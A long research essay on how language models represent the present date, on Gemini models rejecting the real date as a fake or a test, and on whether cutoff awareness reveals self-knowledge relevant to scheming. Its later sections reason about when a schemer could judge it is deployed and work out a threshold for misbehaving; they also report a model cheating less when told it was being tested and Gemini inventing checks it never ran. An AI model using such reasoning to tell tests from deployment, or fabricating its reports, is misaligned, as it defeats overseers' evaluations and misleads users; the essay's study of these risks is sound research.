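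On a much longer timescale, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Time Travel Engine* that the activations for Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern English lie along a continuous curve, and that shifting a model's activations along it produces words like "thou" and "hath". All this work shows that models represent when things happened, but none of it isolates a component that represents the present.

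In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years are, from 1525 to 2524. People tend to see more difference between last year and this year than between 1725 and 1726, so the point where neighboring years seem least alike should be near a model's present. That point was 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, more than a decade before Llama's cutoff. The researchers warn that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates, and they set the reference year to 2025 in their main analysis. The ratings are a much less reliable way to date a model than the verb tense it uses.

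### Does a verb's tense count as a belief?

If a prompt tells a model that the year is 2026 and the model then writes "In 2025 there will be", that mistake alone doesn't show that the model believes 2025 is in the future. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) suggests three tests for whether a model believes a fact: the model should use the fact in related tasks, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally as it represents other things it treats as true.

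The associative year does badly on the first test. Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year in the prompt with one of 29 events, such as the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina. If the models generally distinguished past events from future ones, their verbs should have changed tense for events after 2023. They used the past tense throughout, even for the 2028 Olympics. The prompt may partly explain this, since English speakers rarely begin a sentence with "During the Winter Olympics in Milan" until the Games have happened. But the result still suggests that the models had learned which tense goes with which year without connecting this to what they had learned about events.

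The facts a model recalls can come from yet another year. On the researchers' questions about recurring facts, 81% of the base OLMo2 models' answers were once correct but out of date, and 4% were current. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same pattern in Llama 2, whose training data runs to September 2022 but whose answers to questions about changing facts fitted 2019 best. Fine-tuning on questions with answers from 2022 improved its score for that year by up to 62%, although the questions didn't mention a date. So a model can write as if it is 2023 and say that it is 2023, but still name the prize winners of several years earlier.

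The second test is harder to apply. OLMo2-1B's associative year stays the same when a prompt contradicts it, but it would also stay the same if the model were choosing verbs out of fixed habit. Resistance is evidence of belief only if the model takes in the new date and rejects it, and this model readily repeats the new date when asked. The declarative year, by contrast, changes in response to a single line of text. That might mean that the model held it weakly, or that it sensibly accepted better information, since an assistant ought to take the date from its prompt.

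Telling a model the date can affect more than the year it repeats. Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, moved "now" to different points on a timeline and asked four models how similar the present was to various events. The ratings peaked near the stated present and fell on either side, though this pattern was weaker beyond the near term. The models used the new date in their judgments without being asked to state it, which is closer to believing the date than repeating it would be.

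On the third test, models have a consistent internal representation of a year's tense, similar to how they represent ordinary facts, but no one has found one for the declarative year. The associative year therefore seems deeper, though only as knowledge of how people write about years. Neither notion passes all three tests, so it is safer to call them two learned responses than two conflicting beliefs about the date.

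Slocum and colleagues also found that models abandoned facts placed in a prompt when questioned, and that edits to the weights often changed one consequence of a fact without the others, much as the edits to OLMo2's year did. Training on tens of thousands of varied synthetic documents in which the fact was true worked much better, except for claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. No one seems to have tried this with the current year. The documents would have to discuss recent years in the past tense, name the current one and report its events, as the text in OLMo2's second stage of pre-training did when it moved the associative year by two years. If a model's verb tenses, the year it names and its answers about prize winners then all shifted together, it could have a single notion of the present, and the split in OLMo2 would result from how developers train models.

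## Deployed models that reject the real date

On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. Gemini 3 insisted that it was 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. Karpathy then showed it news articles, images and Google search results, according to TechCrunch's report, republished by BusinessGhana as *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. The model called them AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" in the images.

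Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini 3 found the same headlines, including one about a delay to the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It wrote that its "internal clock was wrong" and apologized for "gaslighting" him. The model has no internal clock, and its stated cutoff is January 2025, so its training data included almost nothing written in the year it had rejected.

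Other press accounts, such as The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, describe the same conversation, so they don't add independent evidence. At least one other person had this argument with a Gemini model before Karpathy did.

### Earlier reports about Gemini 2.5

In April 2025, a user of Google's developer forum posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), which quotes the model's visible reasoning. While helping the user fix a script, Gemini 2.5 described 2025 dates in the output as "far in the future" and attributed them to the clock on the user's machine.

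The user then told the model that the date was April 3, 2025. In its reasoning, the model listed four possible explanations: the user had made a typo (which it rated most likely), sincerely believed it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a computer with the wrong date. It didn't list the possibility that the user was right. Gemini 2.5 then replied that its "internal system clock" gave the date as April 3, 2024. It had evidently copied the day and month from the user and supplied the year itself.

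Evidence of the real date didn't help other users either. In *Time craziness from the past* (2025), a user sent Gemini 2.5 a link to a website that shows the current date, and the model reported that the site gave May 2024. It also dismissed a screenshot of the user's phone, dated March 29, 2025, as "hypothetical". In *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, the model claimed it had checked several news sites and confirmed that the date was June 20, 2024. It had probably invented these checks, since the live sites would have shown a later date. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Feedback* reports that after several days of conversation, the model decided it was talking to a time traveler.

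Two of the wrong dates fall in May and June 2024, the months when the knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash ends, according to Jia's test of market memory. This is what one would expect if the model treated the last period well covered in its training data as the present. However, there are only a few such reports, and users rarely say which version of Gemini 2.5 they used.

These mistakes can waste people's time. One person in the April thread describes asking a model for help with a Windows network, then looking for a date problem that didn't exist because the model kept blaming the date. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* (2026), a user shared a picture of a log from 2026, and the model concluded that the log had a bug.

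### Doubting the search results

Search doesn't always solve the problem, although Karpathy's case suggests it does. In February 2026, a user with search switched on asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its visible reasoning it treated the 2026 dates and references to a second Trump term as signs of satire or an alternate reality.

Three more questions from the user produced similar reasoning. When asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini 3 Pro classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative future products. When asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. It also considered whether a question about the most surprising events of 2026 was a request for a forecast written as news.

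The third case is the strangest because the model described Trump's election victory as part of the invented scenario. The election was in November 2024, two months before Gemini 3 Pro's stated cutoff, and the model's scores on *LLMLagBench* remain high through 2024. So it probably had the information to recognize at least that part of the story as true. It seems to have classed the whole set of results as fiction, including facts from its own training data.

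These four examples come from one user, who gave no failure rate and said the final answers were nearly always reasonable. The user also worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and singled out Gemini for this behavior, but didn't report giving the other models the same questions.

### How a wrong date becomes a suspected test

The cases follow a common sequence. The model treats the end of its knowledge as the present, without allowing for the months of training, release and use that come afterwards, so a later date looks false. It then attributes that date to a typo, a faulty clock, a trick, a hypothetical, a test or a simulation, and it can use the same explanation to dismiss the next piece of evidence.

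A simple calculation shows why the starting assumption matters so much. Suppose a model gives only a 1% chance that the year is 2025. It would expect to see a convincing news screenshot 90% of the time if the year were 2025, and 5% of the time, as a trick or a test, if it were 2024. After seeing one, it should give 2025 a probability of

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

A model that started at 90% would end up above 99% after the same screenshot. Three screenshots would take even the first model to 98% if they were independent evidence, but they aren't, because a person who can fake one can fake ten. A model that treats a trick as likely can therefore stay near 15% even after seeing a lot of evidence.

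This would explain why Gemini 3 rejected the search results that Karpathy showed it but accepted the ones it found itself, since a user can't easily fake the output of the model's own search tool. A model that suspects it is in a simulation is harder to convince, because whoever built the simulation could have faked those results too. In one of the February cases, the prompt stated that the current time was February 12, 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro took this as further evidence of a test. Nobody has shown that the model weighs probabilities in this way, but the calculation shows how a model could keep a mistaken initial belief through sensible-looking steps.

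Some of the doubt is reasonable, because people send models fake screenshots and invented scenarios, and a model without search can't check them. But a model should be far more confident that time has passed since its training than that any particular headline is genuine. The model Karpathy was talking to could have told him that it was probably 2025 or later and that it couldn't verify the news about *Grand Theft Auto*.

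### What a suspected test can change

A model that can take actions and thinks they have no real consequences is a more serious concern than one that wastes reasoning but still answers correctly. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* found that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions in behavioral tests after reasoning that the setting was contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes made such actions more common. Typically, the model treated the setting as a puzzle to solve unconventionally or a simulation it should play along with.

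In those tests, the model was right that the setting was artificial. No one seems to have measured whether wrongly suspecting a test because of the real date has the same effect. It plausibly could, since an agent that mistook a company's real 2026 records for test data might be less careful about deleting them.

False suspicions also make safety tests harder to interpret. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how reviewers searched transcripts for signs that the model knew it was in a test, and found several in which it showed clear awareness of being in a synthetic environment. In one, the model noticed that an email it had just sent was timestamped two hours after the supposed current time, and suggested that this was an artifact of the simulation. If Gemini 3 Pro also suspects a test when a person asks an ordinary question about the news, a mention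 of testing in its reasoning is weaker evidence that it can tell tests from real use.

Google also looked at output from the model's training. In situations that seemed contradictory or impossible, the model's reasoning sometimes became emotional, and in one case included the line "My trust in reality is fading". Google reports that these outbursts sometimes occurred alongside the thought that the environment might be unrealistic. It does not report how often this happened, and none of its published examples involves a model rejecting the current year.

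### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that Gemini's data is old. Gemini 3 Pro came out about ten months after its stated cutoff, and by February 2026 the gap was thirteen months. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a reliable cutoff of May 2025, so it had missed less news. Google's products also don't always supply the date. A reply in the April 2025 thread explains that the Gemini website gives models tools by default, whereas users have to switch them on in AI Studio, Google's testing site for developers. Others in the thread remember AI Studio supplying the date and then stopping. OpenAI adds the date to API requests itself, and *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows GPT-5.1 giving the correct date even though the researchers' prompt didn't contain it. Gemini could therefore attract more complaints than its competitors without being any worse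 at reasoning about time.

That explains the wrong year better than it explains the elaborate suspicion. Heavy reinforcement learning may contribute to the suspicion. In this stage a model works through huge numbers of artificial tasks, and it may score better if it identifies what each task is really testing. Google states that it calculated rewards without looking at the model's reasoning, apart from a penalty for length and minor exceptions. So Google probably didn't reward suspicious reasoning directly. But training also reinforces whatever reasoning comes before a high-scoring answer, and that could include "this is a test".

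Gemini 3 Pro may also have learned the habit from other reasoning models, whose written reasoning Google used to fine-tune it. Google didn't name these models in its report, but if Gemini 2.5 was one of them, some of the examples could have contained its arguments about 2024. The dates in artificial tasks could have a similar effect. The scenario with the mistimed email was set on November 22, 2024, a year before Google published the report. A model trained on many simulated office tasks set in 2024 might learn to expect that year. This is speculation from a single scenario, which Google used for testing and not necessarily for training.

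Another proposed cause is overfitting to benchmarks, meaning that the model has seen so much test material that it treats unusual prompts as tests. The evidence is that Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce a canary string, a unique code that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data. But *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it too, and there are no similar reports of Claude Opus 4.5 rejecting the date. The string also appears in blog posts about evaluations, so a model could learn it without seeing any test questions.

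Training against prompt injection might contribute too. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model that reads it, often by making odd claims about the model's situation. A model trained to distrust such claims might also distrust a surprising headline. Google's report lists several defenses against these attacks but doesn't connect them to models rejecting the real date.

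Google could distinguish between most of these explanations by giving the same 2026 documents to versions of the model saved after each stage of training. If the version from before reinforcement learning only got the year wrong, and the later version's output described the situation as a possible test, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. Outsiders can't do this with Gemini, but they could with an open model that has published checkpoints.

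### Putting the date in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model the date, which a reply to the user with the 2026 log recommended. The model may still not use it, as happened with the prompt dated February 12, 2026.

Google's *Prompt design strategies* implies that Gemini 3 Flash has the same problem. It recommends a clause that tells the model to follow "the provided current time" when it writes search queries, and then adds "Remember it is 2026 this year". The reminder would be unnecessary if the model reliably acted on the date it already had. Developers who copy the clause have to change the year every January, and an earlier version gave the year as 2025.

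The same page recommends telling the model that its cutoff is January 2025. If the model is given only the current date, it has to infer why it doesn't recognize some news. Adding the cutoff shows that its training data ended a year or more ago, which can explain why the news is unfamiliar.

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by claiming that crabs are fictional. If a model treats 2024 as the present, a true statement about 2026 can conflict with its training data in the same way. Google Cloud suggests telling the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth. That could work for summarizing a report from 2026, but it is a poor choice for checking news because it also tells the model to accept any mistakes or lies in the text.

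Giving a model both its cutoff and the current date can also cause trouble if the current date is absurd. *The Date You Didn't Set* searched for the dates that most disrupted six open models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 36.5 percentage points on a general-knowledge test when given a date in the year 3846, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 18.8 when given a date in 1941. The scores fell mostly because the models refused to answer, often on the grounds that the date didn't fit the December 2023 cutoff printed above it. A model can reasonably doubt that it is 1941 and still answer a question about biology.

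Only particular combinations of day, month and year caused this; an implausible year alone was not enough. When the researchers kept the day at July 14 and tried years from 1 to 9999, Llama 3.1 8B never lost more than 5.2 points on that test or on one of school mathematics. For Llama 3.2 3B, changing the cutoff line so that 1941 and 1963 came after the cutoff removed most of the loss. But a cutoff in the year 3000 also removed 40–61% of it, so the model wasn't simply checking whether the date came before the cutoff. No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss in any of the six models. Llama's refusals therefore occurred with dates that no working system would send, whereas Gemini objected to the real date.

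Ordinary dates have a smaller effect. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed whether a model answered correctly on a median of 6.6% of questions, but most of these changes canceled out, so overall scores moved by only about two points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same kind of variation in nine open models. GPT-5.1's score on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to four points over one week in December 2025, while repeated runs on the same day gave identical scores.

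The date's effect on scores seems to have little to do with time. In the open models, no date consistently gave better scores, and rewording the system prompt changed one model's scores by as much as changing the date did. Researchers who compare models should use the same date in every run and report it. For someone deploying an assistant, telling the model the current date is worth a little random variation.

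### Search and further training

Search supplies recent facts that the date alone can't, such as who won an election in 2026. But search also depends on the date. A model that assumes it is 2024 may search for the latest news from 2024, which is presumably why Google's reminder about the year mentions search queries. Even when a model finds the right pages, it can treat them as fiction, as happened in the February cases.

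A developer could address that last problem by fine-tuning a model on conversations that contain dates and news from after its cutoff, in which the assistant accepts that time has passed and checks individual claims where it can. The OLMo2 experiments suggest that this would help a model give the right year, since fine-tuning with a date line in the prompt made the model much better at repeating the year it was given. But its verb tenses hardly changed, so a model might learn to repeat the right year and still reason as if it were an earlier year.

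The examples would need to include false claims too, because a model trained only on true news from after its cutoff might learn to accept any claim with a recent date. They would also need to cover a wide range of gaps between the cutoff and the current date, because a model trained to expect a date six months after its cutoff might still reject one two years after it.

### Whether newer models still do it

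Public reports become less frequent after early 2026. *Google AI studio gives wrong date* (2026) describes a user who was still being told in January that it was 2024. A list of related threads under Ryankk's *It should be 2025* includes a Spanish-language complaint, active later that month, that AI Studio had told someone they were in the future. Newer models may have improved, or people may have stopped posting about a familiar problem.

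Models other than Gemini also reject the real date. In an informal 2026 comparison, Google's open models Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B sometimes disbelieved dates, but not much more often than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B. This counts against any explanation that applies only to Google. No published measurement seems to cover the leading models of late 2026.

Anecdotes can't show how common the problem is. People are more likely to post a conversation in which a model accuses them of forgery than one in which it accepts the date. They also often leave out the system prompt, the tools and the exact model, any of which could determine the response.

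The visible reasoning is also limited evidence of what a model believed. Google found 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the answer, but it assessed the full reasoning and usually shows users only a summary. A summary can make a passing thought look like a settled conclusion. Even the full text might not show whether the model believed the news was fake or was only considering the idea, particularly when it went on to answer correctly.

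A set of 800 prompts that ask Gemini to summarize documents dated 2026 comes closer to a proper test, because it can measure how often the model rejects the date. A fuller version would run every document with and without the current date in the prompt, and with search on and off. It would also include forged documents with the same dates, so that a model would have to accept the date and still doubt the forgeries to score well.

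## What cutoff awareness shows about a model's knowledge of its own training

Outsiders can check a model's cutoff far more easily than its knowledge of what its training rewarded, which matters more to researchers who study scheming. It would be convenient if the easy measurement could stand in for the hard one. The argument that it can runs as follows:

1. A model that states its cutoff correctly has worked it out from what it learned in training.
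2. The ability it used extends to other facts about its training, such as its version, the stage it is in and what the training rewards.
3. The accuracy of a model's cutoff therefore indicates how far the model can locate itself in its training history.

### Correct answers without inference

A model can state the right cutoff without inferring it, because the date may come from its prompt, from post-training examples or from text about other models. The formatting of a conversation can also change what a model reports about itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight small open models with and without their chat template, the standard formatting that marks each speaker's turn. With the template, the models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases such as "I feel". In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that controls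 the disclaimers. Adding it made the models disclaim as if the template were there, while a random direction of the same size had little effect. The study didn't cover dates, but its results are a reason to keep the template constant when comparing models' self-reported cutoffs.

The best reply is to narrow the premise. If a researcher removes the cutoff from the prompt, finds no statement of it in the post-training data, and sees the model give a later date after training on newer news, then the model has very probably worked the date out. This narrower claim is hard to dispute, but almost none of the published results meet its conditions. Even the exact matches in *LLMLagBench*'s table could have come from prompts or post-training.

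### Models that know their family but not their version

If the ability did extend to other facts, a model's own name would be an obvious place to look for it. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, a post of quick experimental results, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models "Which AI model do you think you are?" The questions went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, with no system prompt. A model could make several guesses and give each a probability, and the probabilities didn't have to add up to one. (Guesses of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would therefore give the first a 40% share of the total.)

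The models correctly identified their family, such as ChatGPT or Claude, but not their tier, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. Users of ordinary chat apps seldom notice this because the system prompt includes this information.

Knowing its cutoff would only partly help a model identify itself. Four Claude models, from Fable 5.1 to Haiku 5.5, apparently share a cutoff of June 2026. A model that knew this date exactly and had a list of every Claude model's cutoff could narrow its identity to those four, but would then have to guess. Without web access it wouldn't have the list, because all four came out after June. A model may also have trouble telling which tier it belongs to. As Shankar explains, developers often "distill" a finished model into smaller ones by training them to imitate it.

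Claude Opus 5 could get its own name wrong by carefully examining what it knows, because on Shankar's quiz its knowledge seems to end no later than that of older Claude models. If it estimated its cutoff from the events it remembered and compared the estimate with published cutoffs, it would conclude that it was one of those older models.

Variengien also asked the models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller one, gave themselves similar scores.

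Old data could explain the low guesses. Scores on the index rise with each generation, so a model that has read only about its predecessors will tend to guess a predecessor's score. The similarity between Fable's and Haiku's guesses is more informative. The two have probably read about much the same older models but differ greatly in capability, so if their estimates drew on their own performance, Fable's should have been well above Haiku's. Barkan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that poor awareness of their own capabilities holds AI agents back.

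In a further experiment, Variengien gave the models free access to the web and to a coding environment where they could test themselves. The models barely changed their views. When they did, it was mostly because they found their cutoff and assumed they must be a model released after it.

That inference is sound but crude. A model with data to the end of June 2026 would correctly rule out being Fable 5, which came out on June 9. It wouldn't rule out being Opus 5, which came out in July, unless it also compared its own cutoff with Opus 5's cutoff of May. The result gives the transfer argument some support, since the models used their cutoff as a clue to something else about themselves. But they used little else, although they could have learned a good deal about their abilities from trying a few benchmark problems.

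Variengien suggests that models' picture of themselves may come more from what they have read about earlier frontier models than from their own behavior. Models solve very hard tasks in millions of reinforcement learning episodes, yet they seem to remember nothing about themselves from those episodes.

Models know even their family name less reliably than these results imply. The post *who do llms self identify as* tested 190 models in eight languages with short questions such as "Who are you?", again with no system prompt. To avoid hidden prompts, it excluded any provider that added extra tokens to a one-word message. About 60% of the models gave a wrong family name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The rate across all answers was about 8%, so a minority of models made most of the mistakes.

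When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, they called themselves Claude 95–100% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 misidentified itself only in Chinese. A model that identified itself by examining what it knew shouldn't name a different company when the language changes, so the family name looks more like a trained reply that some prompts fail to trigger.

Models also seem to rely on reputation when asked to recognize their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), they appeared to treat GPT, Claude and occasionally Gemini as the best models, and often attributed high-quality text to them.

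### Why dates are easier than rewards

These failures don't settle whether the ability transfers, because training provides far more evidence of some facts than of others. News, software releases and sports results all carry dates, so the training data contains thousands of clues to where a model's knowledge stops. But the model usually doesn't receive as input the reward scores that reinforcement learning uses to adjust its weights.

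| Fact | Evidence from training | Evidence from prompts and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Thousands of dated events | System prompt, developer's documentation |
| Family | Post-training examples that name the assistant | System prompt |
| Version | Little, unless the developer adds it | System prompt, release announcements |
| Tier | The model's own successes and failures, if it retains them | System prompt, benchmark problems |
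| Present stage | None, because the same weights can be in a test or in use | Recent news, how realistic the task looks |
| What training rewarded | The model's own habits, documents about training methods | Grading code or instructions, if the model can see them |

A defender of the transfer argument can reply that developers and researchers write a lot about how they train models, and that models read it. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (Cam, 2026) cites two recent cases of models reasoning about training. The research organization Apollo reported that GLM-5.3 spontaneously reasoned about how its actions could affect its future behavior through training. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO (group relative policy optimization) reinforces different behaviors.

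GRPO has a model answer the same task several times and compares the scores. In its standard form, an answer with score r gets the weight

advantage = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the first two answers get +1 and training makes them more likely, while the other two get −1 and become less likely. A model that has read about GRPO can know all this, but it still won't know what the grader gave points for, which is the part specific to its own training.

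A model might learn about its grader if someone published a description of it. The Pangolin experiment by Berglund and colleagues suggests that such a description could affect behavior if its wording varied. When the training set only repeated the same wording, accuracy was about 0%. When 10% of the set were paraphrases, the models clearly beat the 2% that an untrained model scored. Larger models did better. All the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

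The researchers also gave models two sources of information about the chatbots. The models learned to favor the more reliable source, though this test covered only recalling descriptions, not acting on them. In another experiment, a model used facts from its training documents in a toy case of reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

These were GPT-3 and the first LLaMA models, which are very weak by current standards. Later work studied the model's own situation instead of invented chatbots. The Situational Awareness Dataset by Laine and colleagues has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). The survey also describes SA-Bench, which tests whether a model can perceive its environment, understand its situation and predict what comes next.

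A model could also try to infer the rewards from its habits. If it notices that it nearly always adds caveats, it might conclude that graders liked them. But Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 failed to tell their own abilities apart, and *Strangers to Themselves* found that models predict the behavior of AI assistants in general better than their own distinctive behavior. On present evidence, a model probably knows a lot about how companies train models and little about how its own training differed.

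### What experiments on introspection add

Perhaps a model could learn about its training by examining its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can examine these states by adding the representation of a known concept to a model's activations and checking whether the model reported it. In some settings, models noticed the addition and named the concept correctly. Some could also recall their earlier intentions and use them to tell their own output from words a researcher had put into their reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

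A year of follow-up work hasn't clarified whether models can introspect. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated earlier experiments on a wide range of models, tested explanations that don't involve introspection, and examined how models' denials that they have mental states affect the results. Shiller calls the findings "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. The models that most plausibly have a real ability are ones that outsiders can't examine internally, so Shiller puts the burden of proof on researchers inside the companies.

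*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a convincing test of introspection. The task must require access to the model's own internal states, so the answer can't be found from the input alone. The model must also represent its own processing, not merely do the task well. Two well-known kinds of experiment did not meet these conditions. In one, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input.

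A cutoff question would also fail to show introspection. A model could list what it remembers from each month and find where the list thins out, and any other model given the list could reach the same date. The transfer argument can still hold, because ordinary reasoning from evidence is enough for it, but that reasoning would extend only to facts for which the model has evidence.

Two training studies suggest that skills of this kind don't transfer easily to other tasks. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect added concepts with 100% accuracy and to name them with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone did little to improve naming, and neither kind of training helped much with other tests of self-modeling.

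Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right. The models' confidence tracked their real accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other subjects it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer. A model that always wrongly gives its cutoff as October 2023 is consistent, so this training could leave it confident in that date. Neither study asked about cutoffs, so they are indirect evidence against transfer.

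### How much a cutoff score could indicate

Even if a model worked out its cutoff through an ability that extends to other facts, its error on the cutoff would be a poor measure of that ability. The published date may be wrong, as at least one of Anthropic's dates for Sonnet 4.6 seems to be, and a line in the prompt can override what the model knows, as it does for GPT-5.4. General ability is also a confounder, since a stronger model may be better at estimating its cutoff and at understanding reinforcement learning simply because it is better at most things.

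Self-reported cutoffs tend to be too early, and averaging over many models reduces random errors but not an error that most models share. It also doesn't separate self-knowledge from general ability. A researcher using cutoff awareness as a rough indicator of self-knowledge would have to measure general ability separately and correct for it.

### What a schemer would need to know

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* defines a training gamer as an AI that understands the process used to train it and tries to get reward on the episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. A schemer does this so that it or other AIs can gain power later. A schemer would need to know roughly what earns reward, that rewards change it, and that it will later be able to act differently.

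That list doesn't include a date or a version name. A model that knew only that it was some recent Claude model in reinforcement learning would know enough to start scheming. Most of what it needed would be general knowledge about training, which it could get from published papers. Carlsmith adds that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead a model to scheme.

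Misjudging its own abilities could matter more to a schemer. If it underestimated itself, it might pass up a plan that would have worked, and if it overestimated itself, it might get caught. Variengien's results suggest that recent models would underestimate themselves, at least if they judged by their own estimates.

### Recent events as evidence of deployment

A schemer that plans to wait must also judge when training and testing are over, and dates can help it do this. If a model sees a real event from after its cutoff, it has good evidence that pre-training is over, though it may still be in a later stage of training. For example, OpenAI may have kept training GPT-6 Astra for three months after its stated cutoff in April 2026, so an event from June would be consistent with training. A real event from October would rule out the original training and any test before the September release,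 though OpenAI could still be testing the model or training a new version of it.

A model that dates its own cutoff too early will mistake some events from before its real cutoff for evidence that it has been deployed. For example, gpt-oss-120b's stated cutoff places every event from 2022 after its training, although its training data covered that year.

People can also invent news or put a false date in a prompt. A model may not act on such evidence unless trained to, but Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given headlines from after their cutoffs.

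A small calculation shows how much recent news could be worth to a schemer. Suppose that misbehaving gains it G in deployment and costs it L in a test, and that p is its probability of being in deployment. Misbehaving pays on average only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L)

If a scheming model would lose nine times as much by being caught in a test as it would gain by acting in deployment, it has to be more than 90% confident that it is deployed before acting. Suppose it starts at 50%, and recent news appears in 80% of deployed conversations and 20% of tests. Seeing recent news raises its confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%, which is still below the threshold. If testers put recent news into 60% of their tests, its confidence rises only to 57%. Developers can therefore easily weaken this evidence by using real, current material in tests. A model that treats real news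 as a sign of a test, as Gemini 3 sometimes does, would need even stronger evidence that it is deployed.

### Ignorance as protection

One view is that models' poor grasp of their own situation lowers the near-term risk of scheming. A model that can't name its version, misjudges its abilities and learns little from web access seems unlikely to choose the right moment to misbehave. It would probably act too early, during a test, or wait too long. Developers would then have more chances to catch a misaligned model before it became good at hiding.

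The opposing view is that prompts and tools can supply whatever information the weights lack. The system prompt in the Claude apps already supplies much of it, and a coding agent can read timestamps in files and logs. A prompt can also describe the model's situation directly, as in an experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026).

That experiment used a honeypot, a task set up to tempt a model to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 had the same information but changed its behavior little, cheating in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

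This pattern worries researchers because a model that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested will pass the test. It doesn't prove scheming, though, since a line about measuring behavior may simply remind the model to follow the rules. To separate the two explanations, peralice could add a line that asks for honest work without mentioning a test. The result also comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, with a line chosen because it had been especially revealing in earlier experiments, and peralice calls it very tentative.

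For deployed assistants, the second view is more convincing. Models may be poor at inferring their situation, but they don't have to infer what the prompt states. A model's ignorance of its situation offers more protection in tests, where developers control the prompt and can leave out anything that gives the test away. But that protection fails if the model recognizes the test from published descriptions. Cam therefore proposes filtering details of specific training environments, tests and oversight methods out of the pre-training text of potentially dangerous models. Cam expects this to be somewhat useful, but admits that the case relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments and wants experiments before making a formal recommendation.

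### A test of transfer

No published study seems to have measured whether models that know their cutoffs also know other facts about their training. A proper test needs models with public training records, so that researchers can check every answer. Ai2's OLMo models are suitable because Ai2 publishes their data, intermediate checkpoints and training logs.

Comparing existing models wouldn't be enough, since they differ in too many ways at once. A researcher could instead take one OLMo model and train several dozen variants that differ at random in three facts:

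- The quarter in which the newest news text ends.
- Which of four collections of text, such as law or medicine, the model trained on last. Every variant would train on all four, so only the order would differ.
- Which of four habits reinforcement learning rewarded, such as giving short answers or asking the user a question.

Because the assignments are random, text about OLMo in a variant's training data can't reveal the answers. The researcher would remove every date from the prompt and template, and every statement about a model's cutoff or training from the post-training data. Each variant would then answer multiple-choice questions about all three facts, in several wordings. Each question would have four options, so guessing would score 25%.

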